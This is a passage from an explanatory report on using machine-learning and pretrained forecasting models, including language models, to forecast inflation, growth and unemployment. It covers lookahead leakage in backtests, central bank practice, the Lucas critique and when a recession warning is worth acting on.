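| Output and income | 0.984 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 1.008 | 0.999 | 1.029 |
| Labor market | 0.958 | 0.971 | 0.935 | 0.991 | 0.976 | 1.038 |
| Consumption and inventories | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 1.003 | 0.986 | 1.014 |
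| Housing | 0.959 | 0.921 | 0.884 | 0.762 | 0.920 | 1.034 |
| Money and credit | 0.970 | 0.994 | 0.978 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.031 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.983 | 0.998 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 1.090 | 1.095 |

*Median RMSE ratio to an AR(1) within each group, after Carriero and colleagues. No model reliably beat the AR(1) for the stock market.*

In housing, Chronos-2's advantage over the AR(1) doubles from 12 percent at one month to 24 percent at twelve. Carriero and colleagues think this is because the AR(1) captures housing's slow movements poorly. The housing series are in levels, not changes, so an AR(1) forecast returns only gradually to the average and can be badly wrong if the average has shifted.

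Suppose housing starts stay 45 percent below their historical average, as they might after a housing crash, and φ is 0.97 per month. The gap is 0.6 in logarithms. The AR(1) predicts that 3 percent of it will close within one month and 31 percent within twelve, so its forecasts are about 2 percent too high at one month and 20 percent too high at twelve. A no-change forecast would be exactly right, and its advantage over the AR(1) would grow with the horizon even though it predicts no movement.

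Leakage could also contribute. At twelve months, the two large pretrained models had housing errors 21 to 24 percent smaller than the AR(1)'s, compared with 8 percent for MACROCAST, which could not have learned about the housing crash in advance. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the larger models' broader training data may explain part of the difference. Broader data could improve forecasts of slow-moving series in general, or they could include the housing data themselves, and the test can't separate these two explanations.

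### Chronos-2 in crises

Chronos-2 has an excellent record outside economics. In *Chronos-2*, a presentation for the European Central Bank, Guerron (2026) reports that the model ranked first among nine pretrained models on a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. But its year-ahead errors for the typical US series were only 0.4 percent smaller than those of an AR(1).

Another 2026 study, *Macroeconomics with Foundation Models* by Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang, compared Chronos-2 with a BVAR on small, medium and large sets of US variables. Guerron-Quintana, a Boston College economist, also works with Amazon and helped develop Chronos-2. According to Carriero and colleagues, the study found that Chronos-2 was more accurate on average and that its advantage was largest during crises, when linear models become unreliable.

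Crises are also when leakage would help most, since a model trained on data from 2008 and 2009 would gain little from it when forecasting a quiet year. Carriero and colleagues' test shows that the BVAR is a weak benchmark at longer horizons.

Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang also trained Chronos-2 further on US macroeconomic data. This made most of the forecasts worse, which they blamed on overfitting to a short sample. Carriero and colleagues had found in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) that such training improved large pretrained models very little. The shortage of macroeconomic data is still a problem when fine-tuning a large model, and MACROCAST's simulated data sets are one way around it.

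### BISTRO and the years in between

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, had more data. For its BISTRO model, Koyuncu and colleagues trained Moirai further on 4,925 series from 63 economies. They tested the model on data from 1995, 2005, 2015 and 2023 onward.

| Target | Shortest horizon | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (1, 3, 6 and 12 months) | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
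| Unemployment (1, 3, 6 and 12 months) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| GDP growth, year on year (1 to 4 quarters) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.44 |

*BISTRO's RMSE ratio to an AR(1), averaged across economies, after Koyuncu and colleagues.*

BISTRO clearly beat the AR(1) for unemployment and GDP growth at the shorter horizons, but a year ahead it was less accurate than the AR(1) on average for all three variables. The paper's text gives a better ratio of 0.85 for inflation at twelve months, but this does not match its tables.

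Results for individual economies differed widely from the averages. For inflation at twelve months, the ratio was 0.48 in the United States, 0.09 in Peru and 3.87 in Sweden. It was below one in 32 of the 59 economies, counting the euro area as a single economy, and the median was 0.94. The extreme ratios probably reflect the small number of forecasts at this horizon, since the test covers only about five years. *BISTRO* (2026), a shorter article in the BIS Quarterly Review, notes large errors for the United Kingdom and New Zealand in 2023–24.

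The test also gave BISTRO information that forecasters lacked at the time. Koyuncu and colleagues left the test years out of the training data but kept the years after them, so the model that forecast 1995 had been trained on most of the next three decades, when inflation stayed low in many countries. The training data also contained indirect information about 1995, because the price levels at the end of 1994 and the start of 1996 almost determine inflation in between. The researchers allowed for publication delays but not for data revisions.

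The BIS also presents BISTRO's forecasts of the 2021 inflation surge as a success. In March 2021, BISTRO, like the AR(1) and Moirai, still predicted that US inflation would return to about 2 percent. From June, it predicted a more persistent rise than they did, and its December forecast was close to the outcome.

But BISTRO's training data included 2021 and 2022. Koyuncu and colleagues argue that BISTRO had not memorized the series, because if it had, it would have reproduced the surge exactly. They add that the training data had no labels and expressed inflation as monthly instead of yearly changes. This rules out perfect recall but not leakage, because a network could learn from many countries that a jump like the one in early 2021 tends to last, without storing any country's exact figures. Retraining BISTRO on data through 2020 and repeating the forecasts would show how much they depended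 on data from those two years.

### Language models as forecasters

A language model's training text can include news reports and economic commentary on the outcomes a researcher wants it to forecast. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024) asked Google's PaLM for inflation forecasts for 2019–2023. PaLM's forecasts had lower mean squared errors than the SPF's in most years and at almost all horizons. Faria e Castro and Leibovici called these forecasts in-sample because the model's training overlapped with the period.

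In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results hold in real time. Every hour from May 13, 2024, to June 30, 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next twelve. They then asked it for the same forecasts as of dates from January 2019 to April 2024, telling it to use only information available at the time.

In the backtest, the model's estimates for the current month followed inflation closely through the large swings before April 2023, the assumed end of its training data. After that, the estimates became less accurate, even though inflation was much more stable. The live forecasts for later months hardly responded to new inflation figures. The first live forecast was for inflation of 2.9 percent in May 2024 and 2.3 percent in May 2025, similar to what a forecast that simply assumed a return to the Federal Reserve's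 target would give.

Memory of the outcomes is only part of the explanation. The only inflation figure in each prompt was an example to show the answer format. In the live prompts the example was 3.2 percent for January 2024, close to the actual rate, and Alam and colleagues can't rule out that the model used it. For dates after its training ended, the model therefore lacked both the outcome and most of the data a forecaster would start from. GPT-4 Turbo is also far less capable than the language models of late 2026. The experiment shows that the backtest was a poor guide to live accuracy, but a newer model with current data might do much better.

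Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. Alam and colleagues cite experiments by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which such instructions failed to block access to later data, and other work in which models recalled some published figures perfectly. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) examined how forecasts respond to changes in the prompt, including false dates. None of the modern language models they tried passed.

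But memory does not always explain a model's answers. *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) compared expectations that GPT formed from newspaper articles with those from surveys of people. The relationship between the two persisted for articles published after the model's training ended, although that check on stock return expectations had only 79 weekly observations.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured memory more directly by comparing ordinary language models with models trained only on text from before a fixed date. Given only a date, even models whose training text predated the outcome reached an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.64 on questions about past GDP, because dates and eras carry some information. Most modern models were better than these at identifying which years had strong growth. But when the researchers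 used the models to estimate GDP growth and inflation in real time, they found no reliable gain from this memory. Any gain in the GDP estimates was too small to detect in a sample of that size, so the result doesn't show that leakage is harmless.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that testing only on later data removes the bias but leaves few observations. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) therefore introduces LiveMacroEval, which collects language models' estimates of economic indicators shortly before the official figures come out. The estimates can be checked quickly, but they can't show whether a model is informative a year ahead.

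## What can policymakers do with such forecasts?

Central banks already use machine learning to prepare interest rate decisions, but mostly to estimate what is happening now or will happen within six months. For longer horizons, they rely on economic models and judgement. One reason is that they need to know what a rate change would do, and they can't learn that from even an accurate forecast.

### Where central banks use machine learning

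The European Central Bank (ECB) has documented its use of machine-learning forecasts in the most detail. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a quantile regression forest, a random forest that forecasts a range of outcomes instead of a single number. Since the end of 2022, ECB staff have used it to help produce short-term inflation forecasts and to assess the risks around the official projections. The model uses 60 variables, such as wages and the prices firms expect to charge. If the official projection lies near the bottom of the model's range, staff treat this as a sign that inflation may turn out higher.

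For the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the forest's range for core inflation, which leaves out energy and food, was mostly or entirely above the official projections. Inflation then exceeded the projections by 0.2 percentage points. Two correct warnings are encouraging, but if the projections are equally likely to be too high or too low, guessing the direction would get both right one time in four. The horizon was also short, since staff made the first of the published forecasts for 2025Q1 in mid-October 2024, less than three months before the quarter began.

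In *Density forecasts of inflation*, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes tested the model over two decades ending in December 2022, using the default number of trees and of predictors tried at each split. It did particularly well up to six months ahead. At longer horizons, up to a year, its performance weakened relative to linear models and surveys, whereas a longer useful horizon would require it to improve there. It also did poorly during and after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Lenza and colleagues recommend using it alongside existing methods, not in place of them.

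The Bank of England uses different models for short and long horizons. According to its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), statistical models supply the figures for the previous and current quarters. The rest of the three-year forecast comes mainly from COMPASS, a structural model, meaning one built from equations for how households and firms behave. Staff also draw on other models and their own judgement.

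The Bank also compared its forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with simpler ones, though not with any machine learning method:

| Alternative forecast | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, autoregression | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, Bayesian vector autoregression | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth, autoregression | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth, Bayesian vector autoregression | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
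| Unemployment, autoregression | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

*RMSE of the alternative divided by that of the Bank's own forecast. Above one means that the Bank was more accurate.*

The Bank of England's two-year-ahead forecasts of inflation and GDP growth were about as accurate as an autoregression's, so accuracy can't be the main reason for using a structural model at that horizon. The Bank has published its code and data, so researchers could add a random forest to the comparison.

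Other central banks also focus on the present. BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) gives examples such as estimating current GDP from newspaper articles, measuring inflation expectations from social media posts, and breaking down services inflation into its sources. The Czech National Bank, by contrast, describes asking two language models, OpenAI's o1 and Grok 2, for medium-term inflation forecasts, using the method of Faria e Castro and Leibovici. Backtests of language models are unreliable, so such forecasts start without a trustworthy track record.

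### The Bernanke review

After the inflation surge of 2021–22, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) found that the Bank's forecasts had deteriorated about as much as those of other central banks, mostly because of global shocks that nobody had predicted. Many of his twelve recommendations therefore concern how the Bank uses its forecasts.

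Bernanke distinguishes two kinds of forecast. An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen, given everything the forecaster knows. A conditional forecast predicts what would happen under a particular assumption, such as energy prices 20 percent higher, whether or not the forecaster expects it. Choosing an interest rate means comparing conditional forecasts for different rates. He recommended that the Bank put less weight on its central forecast and regularly add conditional scenarios. He sees statistical models mainly as a check on economic models, whose assumptions may be wrong.

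The Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve recommendations and acknowledged that a single forecast often does not lead mechanically to the right policy. It used to present its published forecasts as the rate-setting committee's "best collective judgement", but now describes them as projections that a majority considers reasonable baselines. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) includes an assessment of risks and simulations of alternative policies alongside the central projection. Even with a shared projection, the committee voted only 5–4 that month to keep the interest rate at 3.75 percent.

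In *Forecasting for monetary policy*, Coroneo (2025) likewise treats forecasts as tools for managing inflation risks. A more accurate machine learning forecast would improve the central projection, but the Bank would still need another way to compare policies.

### Forecasts learned from past policy

Any model trained on historical data also learns how policymakers used to react. Suppose that tight credit lowers growth a year later by 3 points if the central bank does nothing. Each one-point rate cut adds 1 point to growth, and the bank has always responded to tight credit by cutting rates by 2 points. The effect that shows up in the data is then

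direct effect + effect of the usual response = −3 + 2 = −1

A forest trained on these data will predict that growth falls by 1 point after credit tightens. This is accurate as long as the central bank responds as usual. If rates are already near zero and the bank can't cut them, growth falls by 3 points. And if the bank had always cut rates by 3 points, tight credit would have had no visible effect on growth, and the forest would not have used it as a predictor. A bank that relied on that forecast and left rates unchanged would cause the slump that its earlier cuts had prevented.

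In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, now called the Lucas critique, that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behavior when they expect policy to change. For example, firms that trust the central bank to control inflation may not raise their prices much after an oil shock. If the bank stopped reacting to inflation, they might raise prices more, and a model trained on earlier data would underestimate the increase. The critique matters less when policy follows its usual pattern, because the forecast then correctly includes the usual policy response.

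The same data can also mislead policymakers about the effect of a rate change. In the example, every 2-point cut comes before growth that is 1 point below normal. A model that uses only interest rates would therefore associate a 1-point cut with half a point less growth, even though such a cut actually adds 1 point. Nyman and Ormerod's forest showed a similar pattern, with its growth forecasts for the Great Recession falling along with the Treasury bill rate. This pattern may help a forecaster, but a central bank that used it to set policy would raise rates in a slump.

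Structural models are supposed to avoid this problem by describing why people behave as they do, but they can get the reasons wrong. Bernanke found significant shortcomings in COMPASS and recommended replacing or thoroughly revising it. Researchers can also estimate the effect of rate changes that were not responses to the economy, and the BIS notes that neural networks can help model these. Carriero and colleagues report that Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang have extended pretrained models to scenario analysis. Such scenarios still require causal assumptions that the forecasting record can't test.

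### When a warning is enough

Some decisions depend mainly on how likely a recession is. A finance ministry can set aside money for unemployment benefits, and an employment agency can train extra staff in case claims rise, without knowing what a rate cut would do. A purely predictive model can be useful for decisions like these even if it is often wrong.

In an invented example, the probability of a recession in a given year is 12 percent. A precaution costs 1 and avoids a loss of 5 if a recession comes. A model predicts 60 percent of recessions and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of other years.

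| Situation | Probability | Cost without action | Expected cost | Cost when following the model | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession with warning | 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.072 | 5 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Recession without warning | 0.12 × 0.40 = 0.048 | 5 | 0.24 | 5 | 0.24 |
| False alarm | 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.088 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| No recession, no warning | 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
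| Sum | 1 | | 0.60 | | 0.40 |

Following the model lowers the expected cost by a third, from 0.60 to 0.40, although more than half of its warnings are false. Taking the precaution every year would cost 1, while perfect foresight would reduce the cost to 0.12.

Each correct warning saves 4, the avoided loss minus the cost of the precaution, and each false alarm costs 1. At a false alarm rate *F*, the two balance when

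0.12 × 0.60 × 4 = 0.88 × F

which gives an *F* of about 33 percent. Other changes can also remove the benefit:

| Change to the example | Never act | Always act | Follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Hit rate of 30 percent | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| False alarm rate of 33 percent | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Precaution costs 3 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.72 |
| Recession probability of 4 percent | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
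| Avoidable loss of 20 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

*Expected cost per year.*

The precaution is worth taking if the probability of a recession exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the avoidable loss, here 1/5 or 20 percent. The probability is 0.072/0.160, or 45 percent, after a warning and about 6 percent without one. The model is useful because its warnings move the probability across the 20 percent threshold. If the avoidable loss is 20 instead of 5, the threshold drops to 5 percent, and taking the precaution every year is better than relying on a model that misses 40 percent of recessions.

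Even a weak signal can be useful. In the row with a hit rate of 30 percent, a warning raises the probability of a recession to 29 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 10 percent. Forecasts with these probabilities would have a content of only 4 percent, below the 5 percent threshold that Galbraith and Tkacz used, but they reduce the expected cost by 9 percent.

Justifying the use of a model also takes less evidence than showing that it beats its rivals. With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the model in the example is worth using if its true hit rate is above 18 percent. If it caught three of four past recessions, the 95 percent interval for its hit rate starts at 19 percent, just above that threshold. If it caught only two, the interval starts at 7 percent. The false alarm rate is uncertain too, because false alarms can last. Keeping precautions in place throughout the false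 alarm of 2023–25 would have used up part of the gain from a later correct warning.

Estimating the avoidable loss also requires estimating the effect of acting. For a benefit reserve, a ministry can calculate the avoidable loss from the budget. For a rate cut, it depends on how strongly interest rates affect the economy, and Enzinger and colleagues' correction for publication bias reduced their estimate of that effect by about three-quarters. If the avoidable loss were 1.25 instead of 5, following the model would cost 0.22 a year and doing nothing would cost 0.15, so doing nothing would be better even though the forecast would be just as accurate.

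Preventing recessions can also make a model look less accurate. Suppose the precaution prevents half of the recessions that the model warns of. Over 100 years, it prevents 3.6 of the 12 recessions, and those years count as false alarms. The measured hit rate falls from 60 to 43 percent and the false alarm rate rises from 10 to 14 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. Retraining it on these data would make it give less weight to the warning signs.

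### Ranges instead of single numbers

A policymaker who should act when the probability of a recession exceeds 20 percent can't get that probability from an average growth forecast. A quantile regression forest can estimate it because it keeps all the past outcomes in each final group, whereas an ordinary random forest averages them. Suppose growth in ten similar past quarters was −3, −1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 percent. The average is 1.8 percent, but growth was negative in two of the ten quarters, so the estimated probability of negative growth is 20 percent.

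Models can also forecast a percentile directly. During training, they minimize the pinball loss, which penalizes errors differently depending on their direction. For percentile τ, written as a fraction, an outcome *y* and a forecast *q*, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

For the 95th percentile of unemployment, an outcome one point above the forecast adds 0.95 to the loss, and an outcome one point below it adds 0.05. Minimizing this loss therefore produces a forecast that unemployment exceeds about 5 percent of the time. Carriero and colleagues train MACROCAST this way to forecast nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

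Chi and colleagues found that when forecasting US unemployment one month ahead, the risk of a bad outcome can change while the risk of an unusually good one hardly does. They cite similar work from 2019 by Adrian and colleagues on GDP growth.

Extreme percentiles are hard to estimate several quarters ahead. In 80 quarters of data, the lowest 5 percent of growth figures come from only four quarters, which may all belong to one recession. It is also hard to check whether a range is the right width. The ECB's published range runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile, so it should contain 68 percent of outcomes, or about 27 of 40 over ten years of independent quarterly forecasts. But a range of the right width could contain only 22, or 55 percent, by chance.

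Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England stop publishing its fan charts, which show such ranges, because they had weak conceptual foundations and attracted little public attention. He preferred scenarios, a record of past errors, and a plain description of the risks. He was criticizing how the Bank communicated uncertainty, and staff can still use probabilities internally. Policymakers can use a range to judge how likely a bad outcome is, and a scenario to explain how it might come about and how policy could respond.

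### Judgement and explanations

Staff have information that a model lacks, such as an announced tax increase or a warning from a business contact. But judgement can hide a model's faults if staff keep correcting its forecasts without asking why they are wrong. Bernanke also warned that making small adjustments to the previous forecast can make staff slower to recognise major changes.

Lenza and colleagues found that the forest's median forecasts were about as accurate as the official euro area projections, which include judgement. Both also tended to depart from the linear models' forecasts in the same direction. Staff may therefore already allow for much of the nonlinearity that the forest detects. The more alike two forecasts are, the less there is to gain from combining them. If they are equally accurate and unbiased, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

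mean squared error of the average = (1 + ρ)/2 × mean squared error of either forecast

With a ρ of 0.5, averaging reduces the mean squared error by 25 percent, but with a ρ of 0.9, only by 5 percent. A central bank can test whether a model adds anything by using past forecasts to estimate the weight *c* in

combined forecast = staff forecast + c × (model forecast − staff forecast)

If *c* is close to zero, the model adds nothing to what staff already know. The test works only if staff write down their own forecast before they see the model's.

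Policymakers also want to know why a forecast changed. Arce and colleagues report that wages and expected selling prices were the main forces behind revisions to the core inflation projections in 2025. Such explanations can change with the vintage of the data, as the importance of PCE inflation did in the forest that Agyekum and Obese tested, and with the method used to calculate them. Using real-time data, Agyekum and Obese explained each forecast with the model available at the time, and also explained all of them with one model fitted to the full sample. The unemployment rate was about four times as important with the first method as with the second, and payroll growth was only half as important.

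Staff could therefore recalculate an explanation using several vintages of the data and report only the predictors that remain important. Even a stable explanation describes the forecast, not the economy. Wages, for example, may help predict inflation because both respond to strong demand, in which case holding down wages would do little to reduce inflation.

### What a model should show before it informs a decision

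A model that prompts staff to look more closely at credit conditions needs little proof, because a false alarm costs only some of their time. Before its forecasts influence an interest rate or a budget four to six quarters ahead, it should meet stricter conditions:

1. **Information about the right period.** The model should beat the long-run average for growth, inflation or unemployment in the target quarter itself, not just over the whole period up to it. The gain should also survive without the best-predicted recession or inflation surge.

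2. **A test without hindsight.** The test should follow the protocol described earlier.

3. **Probabilities that mean what they say.** Recessions should follow about 20 percent of the forecasts that give a 20 percent probability. If there are too few recessions to check this, the bank should at least fix the cutoff for a warning in advance and publish the number of false alarms.

4. **Value for a particular decision.** Following the model should cost less than both never acting and always acting. This should still hold with a hit rate near the bottom of its plausible range and a false alarm rate near the top.

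5. **Evidence from different policy regimes.** The model should work both when interest rates were near zero and when the central bank could cut them freely, and preferably in several countries. If it works in only one regime, staff should stop relying on it when policy changes.

6. **A separate estimate of what the policy would do.** This can come from a structural model or from studies of unexpected rate changes, and staff should show how the decision changes if the effect is much smaller than they assume.

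7. **A gain over the existing forecast.** The model should improve on the staff forecast in a live record that includes every forecast it has made. Until that record is long enough, the bank can use the model as a cross-check and ask staff to explain any large disagreement.
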